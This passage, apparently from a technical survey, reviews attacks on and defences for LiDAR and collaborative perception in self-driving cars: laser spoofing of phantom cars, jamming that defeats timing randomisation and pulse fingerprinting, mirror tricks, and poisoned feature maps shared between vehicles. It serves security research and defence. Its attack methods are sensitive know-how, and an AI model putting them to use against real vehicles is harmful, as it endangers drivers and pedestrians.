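The certificate in the example would cover the 51 points that Xiang and colleagues' Chamfer attack added on average, but not the 88 that their Hausdorff attack added. It would only just cover the 36 points that Kim and colleagues' attack moved.

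More groups allow a bigger lead, but each group has fewer points. A cloud of 1,024 points split into 350 groups would leave about three points in each, far too few to recognise a chair, so a vote like the one above needs a much denser cloud. With 10,000 points, each group would have about 29. An ordinary classifier does badly on such sparse input. PointCert gave its strongest guarantees when the classifier had been trained on the sparse groups themselves. If the user cannot retrain the classifier, a second network can fill in each group before classification. This worked less well than retraining but better than leaving the groups as they were.

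The proof covers a limited number of altered points, however far they move. It is therefore strong against an attack that places a few points anywhere, but useless against one that shifts the whole surface slightly, because that can change every vote at once. Rotating the object slightly has the same effect. Sun and colleagues considered such guarantees too weak to help in practice, and instead measured robustness against small shifts of every point.

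A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. If most groups of points from a stool are classified as a chair, the certificate applies to that wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test objects that the vote classifies correctly and with a large enough lead to withstand a given number of changes. This share shrinks as the number of changes grows, and an object classified by a narrow lead has almost no protection. The guarantee applies only to the voting system, so an operator who wants it also has to accept that system's accuracy on clean objects.

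## Attacks on LiDAR in the physical world

The attacks on shape classifiers edit coordinates in a file, but a roadside attacker can only change the light that reaches a car's LiDAR sensor. This limits which points the attacker can add, move or remove.

A LiDAR sensor fires a laser pulse in a known direction and waits for the echo. If the echo arrives after a time $\Delta t$, the sensor records a point in that direction at the distance

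$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An ordinary sensor does not check where the light came from. If a pulse from another laser arrives during the wait and is stronger than the true echo, the sensor calculates the distance from that pulse instead. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a fake echo that comes one nanosecond late puts the point 15 cm too far away.

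An attacker with a laser can move a point towards the sensor or away from it, but not sideways. Each pulse normally yields one point, so a fake echo replaces the true one, and the same laser can make objects appear or disappear. An attacker without a laser can place something in the sensor's view, such as a specially shaped object or a mirror.

Most of this research concerns self-driving cars. Fooling a car's object detector does not necessarily cause a crash, because the driving software also tracks objects from one scan to the next before it decides whether to brake.

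### Fake cars from a few points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, to make its detector report an obstacle about five metres ahead of the car. They first tried laser patterns from earlier work, such as a fake wall, but the detector reported no obstacle for any of them. Their laser covered only about 8 degrees horizontally, too narrow to span a car at that distance.

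They then searched for patterns that would exploit the detector. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight features, such as the greatest height and the number of points. A neural network estimates how likely each cell is to be part of an obstacle, and later steps group the cells into objects. If $X$ is the real point cloud, $T'$ the fake points and $\Phi$ the step that computes the features, the attack solves

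$$\min_{T' \in \mathcal{A}} \; L\big(\Phi(X) \oplus \Phi(T')\big)$$

where $\oplus$ merges the two sets of features and $L$ falls as the network becomes more confident in the fake obstacle. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains only patterns that the laser can produce, according to measurements on a real sensor. It replaces the limit on pixel changes in image attacks. To stay within it, the attack transforms the fake pattern as a whole instead of moving its points one by one.

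Optimisation alone succeeded only 30% of the time because it often got stuck at poor solutions. Starting the search from many sampled positions raised the success rate to about 75%. The attack needed full access to the model.

About 60 fake points were enough to fool Apollo, although a real car at that distance produces about 2,000. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) traced this gap to how detectors handle occlusion. A car behind another car may produce only a few dozen points, because the front car blocks most of the laser pulses. A detector has to recognise such cars, so it learns to accept sparse clusters. But a real car five metres ahead on an empty road could not produce such a sparse cluster, because nothing would block the pulses. None of the three types of detector that Sun and colleagues tested made this distinction.

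The attack starts from a computer model of a car, hides parts of it behind simulated obstacles, and calculates which points a LiDAR sensor would record from the rest. The attacker then uses a laser to fake those points just in front of the victim, without needing any knowledge of the detector. The laser could fake at most 200 points within 10 degrees, but 60 were enough to succeed more than 80% of the time on all three detectors, in tests on about 15,000 recorded scenes. Of 20 patterns optimised with the earlier method that fooled a newer version of Apollo, none fooled either of the other two detectors.

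Sun and colleagues also used occlusion for defence. Their check, CARLO, examines the laser pulses that reach each detected box. A real car stops most of them, but a fake made of 60 points has gaps that let pulses through to the road behind it. CARLO rejects boxes that are too empty, which cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector, SVF, first analyses the scene from the sensor's viewpoint, where it is clear what blocks what, and then adds the result to the three-dimensional data. It lowered the success rate to 2.3%. Sun and colleagues report that both defences withstood adaptive attacks, but their threat model assumed that a laser could fake at most 200 points.

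### What newer sensors prevent

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the laser's optics and electronics and far exceeded the earlier limit of 200 points, faking more than 6,000 across more than 80 degrees. They could arrange the points in chosen shapes, including a car, a person and a line of text. This laser can fake a complete nearby car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector. A complete fake also overwrites the echoes that would otherwise reveal gaps, and Sato and colleagues argue that occlusion checks may fail against it.

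The study covered nine LiDAR models, and the researchers measured fake points on seven of them. They could draw a chosen shape on only one of the seven, the VLP-16, an older Velodyne sensor that nearly all earlier studies had used. Another old Velodyne sensor fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's beam is too wide to hit only one receiver, so fake points come in pairs at the same distance.

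Newer sensors have features that manufacturers added to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. The most common is timing randomisation, in which the sensor varies the moment of each pulse. An attacker who cannot predict that moment cannot choose the distance of the fake point. Sato and colleagues modelled a fake point that was meant to appear at position $x$ as

$$x' = x + \big(\delta_{\mathrm{rand}} + \delta_{\mathrm{inner}} + \delta_{\mathrm{inter}}\big)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|_2}$$

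The fraction is the direction from the sensor to the point, so every error moves the point along that line. The attacker's equipment causes two of the errors. $\delta_{\mathrm{inner}}$ is typically about 10 cm and differs for every point, while $\delta_{\mathrm{inter}}$ is about 35 cm and shifts the whole shape from one scan to the next. $\delta_{\mathrm{rand}}$ comes from the sensor's timing. It is zero on the VLP-16 and typically between 1.5 and 110 metres on the five randomised sensors, enough to scatter a fake car along the road.

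Sato and colleagues used this model to add fake cars to recorded scenes. Against five detectors trained on KITTI, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time without randomisation. Its average success rate over the five randomised sensors was between 16% and 34%. They counted any overlap between a detected box and the fake car as a success, which favours the attacker.

The protection from randomisation depended heavily on the detector's training data. Sato and colleagues tested five versions of PointPillars, a widely used detector, each trained on a different dataset. With randomisation, the attack on the version trained with Apollo's data succeeded 10% of the time on average, but the version trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, reported the fake car every time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so it still detected a badly scattered fake. Sato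 and colleagues recommend as much randomness as possible, but in their results more randomness did not always protect better. With the KITTI version, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on the sensor with the least randomness and 60% of the time on the one with the most.

Sato and colleagues tested a sensor that uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends pulses in pairs and appears to accept only echoes with the right gap between them. Random pulses sometimes match by chance, and the researchers got 113 fake points past the check. This level of fingerprinting lowered the success rate of fake-car attacks by only 3% on average, because 100 points are enough to fool most detectors.

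### Hiding real objects

Researchers first hid objects from LiDAR detectors by controlling individual fake points. In 2021, Hau and colleagues showed that fake points inside a car's bounding box could make a detector miss the car, since a real car's points lie mostly on its surface. In 2023, Yulong Cao and colleagues used a more direct method that makes the sensor discard the object's points. LiDAR sensors ignore echoes from closer than a minimum distance because they are unreliable, so the attacker moves all of the object's points to within that distance. Both methods require the attacker to predict when the sensor will fire, and randomising the firing times prevents this.

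Jamming works without this knowledge. The attacker sends pulses more often than the sensor does, so that a false echo interferes with every measurement in the target area. The object's points scatter to random distances and look like noise. In an outdoor test, Sato and colleagues used this method to make Apollo's detector miss five real cars at once for more than ten seconds.

Timing randomisation lowered the success rate of jamming by 35% on average compared with the VLP-16, and fingerprinting lowered it by 63%. Fingerprinting helps more against jamming than against fake cars because it lets only about 100 false echoes through, which may be enough to create a fake car but too few to remove most of a real one.

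Training data also affected how easily an attack could make PointPillars miss real cars, but the effect was reversed. The versions most easily fooled by fake cars were the least likely to miss real ones, because they could still recognise a car from the few points that remained.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested jamming on a moving car. The researchers built a roadside device that finds the LiDAR by the infrared light it emits, tracks it and aims a laser at it from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the researchers checked whether a detector found the pedestrian in the recorded scans.

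They also developed a version of jamming that works against sensors with fingerprinting. More frequent pulses are more likely to match the fingerprint by chance, but they overheat the laser. The new version fires only while the sensor is scanning the area to be hidden, which gives the laser time to cool. In stationary tests, it removed at least 96% of the points in an area wide enough to hide a pedestrian.

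The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates. The two sensors used different detectors.

| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised sensor, no attack | Randomised sensor, jammed | Fingerprinted sensor, no attack | Fingerprinted sensor, jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
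| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The attack on the randomised sensor hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres.

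The results for the fingerprinted sensor are weaker than they look. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect there. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success at short range to the attack device sometimes failing to receive the sensor's light, which it needs to time its pulses. There were only four runs at each speed, so small differences between rows mean little.

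Jamming is at least easy to notice. Sato and colleagues point out that software could recognise the scrambled points and slow the car down, but this would not reveal what is hidden behind the noise.

Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, try to recover the hidden scene. The true echo still reaches a jammed sensor, but the sensor normally keeps only the strongest peak in the signal and throws the rest away. Their defence, PULSAR-Net, works on the whole signal. It also uses the fact that many modern sensors measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to hit all the receivers together, so they all pick up the same false pulses, while the true echoes differ because they come from different objects. In outline, the defence treats the recorded signal $\tilde{A}$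 as a sum and removes the attacker's part with a mask $M$:

$$\tilde{A} = S + F + N, \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{A} \odot (1 - M)$$

$S$ contains the true echoes, $F$ contains the attacker's pulses, and $N$ is noise. A neural network predicts $M$, which is 1 wherever the signal belongs to the attack. The strongest remaining peak in each direction gives the repaired point. Simply subtracting the pattern that the receivers share did not work, because it left some attack pulses in place and produced many false detections.

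Yoshida and colleagues trained the network only on simulated jamming, and they randomly shifted the attacker's timing by small amounts so that the network would not depend on perfectly regular timing. On a real LiDAR that they had developed with a manufacturer, the network reconstructed 92% of the hidden vehicles when the car was stationary and 73% when it was moving. A software update alone would not be enough to add the network to existing cars, because their sensors usually discard the full signal it needs.

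### Shaped objects, mirrors and other sensors

An attacker can also place an object in the scene for the sensor's own laser pulses to reflect off. In 2020, James Tu and colleagues designed an object that, when placed on a car's roof, makes a detector miss the car. Neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting can help, because the sensor measures the object correctly. This is the closest physical equivalent of the digital attacks that add a cluster of points, except that the object has to produce a suitable cluster from wherever the sensor is.

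Attackers can fool systems that compare LiDAR with a camera, an obvious defence because a laser that fakes a car in the point cloud leaves the camera image unchanged. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues presented the frustum attack, which places fake points in line with a real vehicle so that the camera image appears to confirm them. Yulong Cao and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a specially shaped object could escape detection by a system that combines both sensors. An object's shape affects both its camera image and its point cloud, so an attacker can search for a single shape that fools both sensors.

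Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, needed only ordinary flat mirrors, at a total cost of about 60 dollars. A mirror can send a LiDAR pulse sideways to another surface, and the echo comes back by the same route. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records the distance

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

The pulse first travels $d_{LM}$ to reach the mirror, then a further $d_{MS}$ to reach the reflected surface. If the mirror is 5 metres from the LiDAR and reflects a wall 4 metres from the mirror, part of the wall appears 9 metres from the LiDAR, behind the mirror.

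Yahia and colleagues tested this attack on CenterPoint, a standard detector. Two mirror tiles produced an "unknown" object. Four tiles produced a "car" with 65% confidence, and six raised the confidence to 74%. The false points came from the sensor's own pulses rather than an attacker's laser, so fingerprinting would presumably accept them.

A mirror can also hide objects. Yahia and colleagues stood one in front of a traffic cone, where it reflected the LiDAR pulses towards the ground. Autoware, an open-source driving system, marked the space as free at every angle they tried. An ordinary board would also hide the cone, but the board itself would appear as an obstacle.

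The only defence tested was a thermal camera. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warmer road, and nothing unusual where the LiDAR reported a phantom car. Hot weather reduces this contrast, and the camera may not be able to resolve small or distant mirrors.

Yahia and colleagues also propose a monitor that raises an alarm when LiDAR and camera disagree. But the two sensors also disagree in normal driving. At night, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects clearly, and a car that dismissed every LiDAR detection the camera did not confirm would ignore that pedestrian. They did not build the monitor, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

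### Nine detectors under the same attacks

Most of these studies tested older detectors that process one scan at a time. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) compared nine newer detectors on simulated attacks. They altered 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of self-driving car data, and switched the attack on and off every 3.2 seconds.

For phantom cars, they copied the points of real cars from other scenes and placed them 15 to 20 metres ahead. The simulation deleted fake points that lay behind real objects and real points that lay behind the phantom. The phantom either stayed a constant distance from the moving car or stayed in one place on the road. The largest phantoms had 500 to 1,000 points, which is modest by current standards. Zhang and colleagues cite one laser system that injected 4,200 points and a device that injected 16,000 using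 electromagnetic interference instead of light.

To hide a car, they deleted points in a sector aimed at it, using the removal rates that Sato and colleagues measured in 2025. Those rates were 97% for a 10-degree sector, 100% for 20 degrees and 90% for 60 degrees, where removal is less complete because a wider sector needs more pulses.

The table gives the attacks' success rates and each detector's average precision without an attack. The phantoms are the largest ones at a fixed place on the road.

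| Detector | Scans used | Average precision | Phantoms detected | Cars hidden, 10° | Cars hidden, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 90% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 84% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 87% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 85% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 84% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, 4 scans | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 75% | 59% |
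| MSF, 4 scans | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 73% | 53% |
| MSF, 8 scans | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 72% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 68% | 50% |

With a 20-degree sector, which removes every point, the attack hid at least 94% of the targets from every detector. The success rates for hiding may be somewhat inflated, because a car counted as hidden even when the detector found it but drew a box that overlapped the car's true box by less than 70%.

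Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors are better at finding hidden cars but easier to fool with phantoms. The number of scans a detector uses seems to explain more of this pattern than its accuracy does. All four detectors that combine scans accepted more phantoms and lost fewer real cars than the single-scan detectors. DSVT uses one scan and is nearly as accurate as the best detectors in the table, but its results under attack are close to those of the other single-scan detectors.

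LoGoNet's results show that adding cameras does not automatically protect a detector. LoGoNet mistook as many phantoms for real objects as DSVT did, although no phantom appeared in the camera images. It uses the images to enrich the LiDAR data and does not check whether the two agree.

Detectors that combine scans do not check for consistency over time either. In an attack meant to hide cars from the four-scan version of CenterPoint, the first attacked scan hid about 47% of the targets, and attacking all four scans hid about 90%. When one clean scan then arrived, the share fell to about 15%, although the three older scans were still corrupted. The newest scan has the most influence on the decision, so the detector recovers quickly but also does little to reject a car that appears suddenly.

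A benchmark score can fail to show the problem at all. PTT reported half of the largest fixed phantoms as cars, yet its average precision stayed at 74.9, because one phantom is a small error among all the real objects in a scene. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had confidence scores above 0.7, so raising the confidence threshold enough to remove them would also remove real objects.

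Zhang and colleagues tested only one defence, a memory module for PHiM that predicts where objects should be and compares the prediction with the new data. It lowered the success rate for hiding cars in every setting, by at most 4.6 percentage points, but raised the success rate for phantoms in five of six settings, by up to 5.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method is responsible. To give a detector more examples, developers copy cars from one scene and paste them into another, often in ways a real LiDAR would not have recorded. This closely resembles the phantom attack, so the detector may learn to accept pasted cars. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report training the same detector without pasted cars, which would be needed to test it.

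### From a wrong detection to a crash

Hiding a car from LiDAR is dangerous only if the attack starts early enough and lasts long enough. Sato and colleagues (2023) simulated a car running Apollo and driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan, with ten runs per condition. When jamming began 18 metres or more from the sedan, the car hit it in all ten runs, with both older sensors and a randomised one. When jamming began at 10 metres, the car hit it at most once, probably because it had already started to brake.

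With the fingerprinted sensor, the simulated car never crashed, although the same attack had hidden the sedan from the detector up to 32% of the time. Sato and colleagues think Apollo's tracking of objects from scan to scan made up for the missed detections. This is the best evidence here that consistency over time can protect a car, but the simulation predates the jamming method designed to defeat fingerprinting.

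The 2025 study includes a real crash, in a separate test from the one at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues had Autoware drive a small vehicle towards an inflatable car. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short. With jamming, it hit the inflatable at 5 km/h, a speed they chose to avoid damage. No one in these studies crashed a self-driving car at high speed. The vehicle had an older sensor without randomisation or fingerprinting, and it found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. The crash shows that removing points can defeat a complete driving system, but it is not evidence about learned detectors.

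Phantom obstacles, unlike removal attacks, make the car react to something that isn't there. When Cao and colleagues fed their fake obstacles into Apollo's simulator, a moving car braked hard and a car waiting at a traffic light stayed stopped. Later tests on real vehicles had similar results. In the 2025 study, a fake wall brought the Autoware vehicle to a stop from 15 km/h and kept it there for as long as the attack continued. A phantom can also do harm much faster than a removal attack, since a few false scans may be enough to trigger emergency braking.

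Mirrors also created a phantom obstacle for a full-sized car that Yahia and colleagues ran with Autoware at 8 km/h. The car stopped for the phantom in every successful trial. When the mirror was at a shallow angle, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car braked abruptly in the middle of its turn. They studied collisions only in simulation, where a car travelling at just over 25 km/h stopped for a phantom within about a second and the car behind hit the stopped car. The collision also depended on the simple rule that the following car used to keep its distance.

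## False messages between vehicles that share what they see

A parked truck can hide a pedestrian from one car's LiDAR while a second car further along the road has a clear view. In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles send each other what they sense, and each combines the messages with its own data before detecting objects. Drones and roadside sensors can take part too. An attacker who controls one participant can send false data without needing a laser or mirror. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because they prove who sent a message, not that its contents are true.

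What the attacker can alter depends on what the vehicles share. If they share raw points, the attacker can add or delete points anywhere in its own scan, which gives it far more freedom than a roadside laser would, though the altered scan should still look like one a LiDAR could have recorded. If they share finished detections, the attacker can invent a box, or send a shifted box that replaces the correct one when the victim merges overlapping detections. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, call attacks on shared detections trivial.

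Most current systems share learned features instead, because raw points take too much bandwidth and boxes leave out too much detail. Each vehicle runs the first part of a detection network on its own scan and sends the resulting feature map, a grid of the surroundings seen from above with a list of numbers for each cell. The victim aligns the grids, combines them and runs the rest of the network on the result. An attacker can change any number in its own map, but the victim also uses the honest vehicles' maps, and it is not obvious which changes would make the network miss a car.

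### Small changes to a feature map

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, found those numbers with projected gradient descent. Vehicle $i$ turns its sensor data into a feature map $m_i$, and the victim computes its detections $Z$ from all $N$ maps. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to its own map:

$$Z' = G(m_1, \dots, m_i + \delta, \dots, m_N), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1$$

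No number changes by more than 0.1, so the false map is hard to tell from the true one. Random changes of the same size did not affect the detections.

A detector first proposes many candidate boxes, each with a probability for every class of object and for background. For a candidate $z$ and its version under attack $z'$, the attacker minimises the sum of

$$\ell(z', z) = \begin{cases} -\log(1 - p'_u)\cdot \mathrm{IoU}(z', z) & \text{if } z \text{ was an object of class } u \\ \lambda\, p'_v \log(1 - p'_v) & \text{if } z \text{ was background} \end{cases}$$

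The first line hides real objects, because the loss falls as the class that the network originally predicted becomes less likely or the box moves out of place. Here $p'_u$ is the probability of that class, and IoU is the two boxes' shared volume divided by their combined volume. The second line invents objects, because the loss falls as $p'_v$, the probability of the most likely object class, rises. The paper prints the second line with a minus sign, but minimising that would make the invented object less likely, so the sign is probably an error. Both lines use the network's own output without the attack, so the attacker does not need the correct labels.

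A detector keeps only the most confident of several overlapping candidate boxes. The attack's loss, $-\log(1-p)$, has a slope of 10 at a probability of 0.9 and 2 at 0.5, so it pushes hardest on the boxes the detector would otherwise keep. Reversing the ordinary training loss pushes harder on the less confident boxes, with a slope of 1.1 at 0.9 and 2 at 0.5. With two vehicles in the scene, the reversed training loss lowered average precision to 20.8, and the attack's loss lowered it to 7.55.

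These figures come from an existing dataset of recorded drives, for which a simulator had calculated what other vehicles in the scene would have seen. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the real one by 70%. The LiDARs produced ten scans a second, which leaves little time for computing an attack, so the attacker took a single gradient step per scan. It started each step from the change it had used on the previous scan, after rotating and shifting that change to allow for its own movement:

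$$\delta_{t+1} = H(\delta_t) - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

$H$ is the rotation and shift, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the losses above. The single steps add up to a long optimisation over many scans. When the attacker started afresh each time, average precision fell only to 57.0. Leaving out the correction for movement made almost no difference.

### Dilution by honest vehicles

One attacker cut average precision from 82.19 to 7.55 when the scene contained two vehicles, but only from 92.94 to 76.18 when it contained six. Part of the reason is that if the victim takes the mean of $N$ maps, a change of $\delta$ in one of them moves the mean by $\delta/N$. A change of 0.1 moves the mean of two maps by 0.05 and the mean of six by about 0.017.

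The table compares three ways of combining the maps. V2VNet, the detector in these tests, normally combines them with a graph neural network, which processes the messages further and takes averages as it does so.

| How the victim combines maps | 2 vehicles, clean | 2, attacked | 4, clean | 4, attacked | 6, clean | 6, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.09 | 0.90 | 89.25 | 12.93 | 92.43 | 41.77 |
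| Graph network with means | 82.19 | 7.55 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 92.94 | 76.18 |
| Graph network with medians | 82.11 | 12.80 | 87.12 | 67.70 | 90.75 | 86.30 |

Dilution alone cannot explain the result, because a plain mean dilutes the attack in the same way and still fell to 41.77 with six vehicles. The graph network's processing evidently removes much of the attack's remaining effect.

Replacing the means with medians helped most with four or more vehicles, where one extreme value is clearly in the minority. It lowered performance on clean data by two to three points, since a median discards information. The gain may overstate how much protection medians give, because median pooling inside a single PointNet had mainly slowed attacks down, and slowing most hinders an attack that takes only one step per scan.

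Adding more attackers undoes the dilution. When two of four vehicles were attackers, average precision fell to 39.02 if each attacker computed its change alone and to 28.31 if they optimised their changes together. Three cooperating attackers lowered it to 12.07.

Adversarial training protected the network well against a single attacker, but less well when there were more attackers than in training. Tu and colleagues trained the network on attacked feature maps, and with four vehicles it then scored 90.00 against one attacker and 90.09 against none. Without adversarial training, the network scored 89.93 when not attacked, so the training did not reduce its clean performance, whereas it lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers by several points. Defence is easier here because most of the victim's input, including its own map, is unaltered. The same adversarially trained network scored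 81.95 against two cooperating attackers and 75.28 against three, while a network trained against three scored 88.51 against three.

Adversarial training also worked less well against a kind of attack not used in training. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a detector against projected gradient descent and measured an average precision of 75.6 under that attack. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the same detector scored 43.2, below the 64.1 that the victim vehicle achieved by ignoring the other vehicles' messages.

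### Attacking a model without its weights

These attacks assume that the attacker has the victim's network. This is realistic if every vehicle runs the same software, because the attacker can inspect its own copy. Otherwise, the attacker can try a transfer attack, which develops the false message on a substitute network. When Tu and colleagues tried an ordinary transfer attack with two vehicles, it lowered average precision only from 82.19 to 81.31, even though the substitute had the same design and training data as the victim's network.

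Transfer attacks on images work because both models take the same input, so pixel 500 represents the same part of the image in each. The channels of a feature map have no fixed meaning across models. Training rewards a network for correct detections but doesn't directly constrain its intermediate features, so two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features. One might record the edges of cars in its third channel and the other in its fortieth. A change computed for the first network's channels is then close to random noise for the second.

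Tu and colleagues got around this by assuming that the attacker can eavesdrop. It collects feature maps that the victim's network produced, though without the scans they came from, so it cannot simply train its substitute to copy them. Instead it trains a third network, a discriminator $D$, to tell the two kinds of map apart, and trains the substitute to fool it:

$$\min_{F', G'} \max_{D} \; L_{\mathrm{task}} + \beta\big[\log D(F(x)) + \log(1 - D(F'(x)))\big]$$

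$F$ is the victim's encoder, $F'$ and $G'$ are the two halves of the substitute, and $L_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the substitute's ordinary detection loss. The substitute has to detect objects well using features that look like the victim's. Attacks computed on it lowered average precision to 72.45. Alignment made a larger difference on a second task, in which simulated drones photographed objects on a table. There, attacks lowered the score from 66.28 to 42.59 with alignment, but only to 66.21 without it. An attacker with the victim's weights still does far more damage than one without them.

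### Faking a chosen object

Tu and colleagues' attack creates errors wherever it can. An attacker who wants a particular car to brake must make it detect a specific false object or miss a specific real one. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) presents such attacks.

When vehicles share raw points, the attacker uses ray casting to calculate where each laser pulse would have landed if a car had stood at the chosen place, or if the real car had been absent, and sends those points instead of the true ones. When vehicles share features, this method works less well because the honest vehicles' maps outweigh the false one. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, describe how the 2024 attack deals with this. It starts from a prepared change instead of from zero and restricts the change to the area around the chosen object.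 Then, as Tu and colleagues had done, it refines the change by one gradient step per scan and carries it over to the next. The attacker has to finish before the victim combines the maps, so it works from the other vehicles' earlier messages instead of waiting for their current ones.

The same study proposed a defence, CAD, in which vehicles compare maps of occupied and free space. CAD raises an alarm when the combined detections put a car over more than about 2.7 square metres of road that another vehicle sees as empty. A phantom car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 7.2 square metres of empty road, which is enough to raise the alarm. But if the attacker only shifts a real car's detected position half a metre sideways, the overlap with empty road is 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres, which is too small to raise it.

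### Small shifts that make a car brake

PosePert, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, slightly shifts the detected position of a real car in scan after scan. It calculates the points that four virtual LiDARs would record if the car stood at the false position, converts them to features, and multiplies those features by a factor of up to 3 so that they outweigh the honest vehicles' features. A small network, trained in advance, then corrects the result. Erasing the real car and adding a fake one half a metre away does not work, because the two boxes overlap and the two goals require opposite changes to the same features.

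In tests of PosePert on single scans, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the detected box overlapped the attacker's chosen box by more than half in 75% to 94% of simulated cases, depending on the detector, and in 76% of real recordings. An adapted version of the 2024 attack did so 9% to 19% of the time. PosePert took 36 milliseconds per scan, about half as long as the adapted attack.

Small false shifts in a car's position are dangerous because the victim's software uses them to predict where that car will go. Suppose a car in the adjacent lane appears 0, 0.25 and 0.5 metres closer than it is in three successive scans, a tenth of a second apart. It then seems to be moving sideways at 2.5 metres per second, and software that projects this two seconds ahead places it 5 metres over, in the victim's lane. Real tracking software smooths out much of the jump. With shifts limited to half a metre, the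 predicted path was typically off by 3 to 5 metres.

Zhang and colleagues counted a case as dangerous if the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. An attacker with full access to the prediction software made 25% to 46% of simulated cases dangerous, but only 11% of real recordings. All of these cases began with the other car less than 10 metres away.

When a simulated car acted on the false positions, it braked needlessly on clear roads in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second on average. In a second test, the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the victim's lane, and the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs.

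### Vehicles with different models

In practice, cars from different manufacturers will carry different sensors and networks, so they need a translation step that converts one vehicle's features into a form another can use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, tested five translation systems and found that most gave the victim little protection against the attacker's carefully chosen numbers, which translation might be expected to scramble.

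The HetPoison attack is designed to make objects disappear. A generator network, trained in advance, turns each scan's feature maps into a false message in about 2 milliseconds. The table compares HetPoison with a search that takes 500 gradient steps on every scan and is given the real objects' locations. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Translation system | How it translates | No attack | 500-step search | HetPoison |
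|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Trains each sender to use a common format | 86.6 | 27.7 | 20.0 |
| STAMP | Converts features with small adapter networks | 89.9 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| CodeFilling | Replaces features with entries from a shared list | 87.6 | 80.0 | 70.9 |
| GenComm | Regenerates features with a diffusion model | 88.0 | 36.9 | 76.8 |
| UniTrans | Converts features with a transformer network | 88.2 | 6.2 | 12.8 |

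The search took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds per scan on a computer meant for vehicles, but only a tenth of a second is available. Its scores on GenComm and UniTrans therefore show only what an attack could do in principle, while HetPoison's results could happen on the road.

Surprisingly, one pass through a generator beats a 500-step search that uses the correct answers. The search is limited by its gradient. In the first three systems, each cell of the output depends almost entirely on the same cell of the message, and the attacker's loss counts only the cells where a real object's box sits. More than 99% of the numbers in the message therefore have no gradient, much as most points have none in PointNet. The search suppresses detections in the few cells that have a gradient, but the system still detects the car in neighbouring cells. HetPoison's generator learned to change those neighbouring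 cells too. When Wang and colleagues confined its changes to the cells with a gradient, HEAL's score rose from 20.1 to 32.6.

The attacker could make large changes to each number, up to the size of the victim's own value at that position or the average size of the victim's values, whichever was larger. Even random changes within this limit lowered HEAL's score to 74.4. The damage comes from false data rather than from the loss of a helper, since in a test on real recordings an attacker who sent only zeros changed the score by about one point at most.

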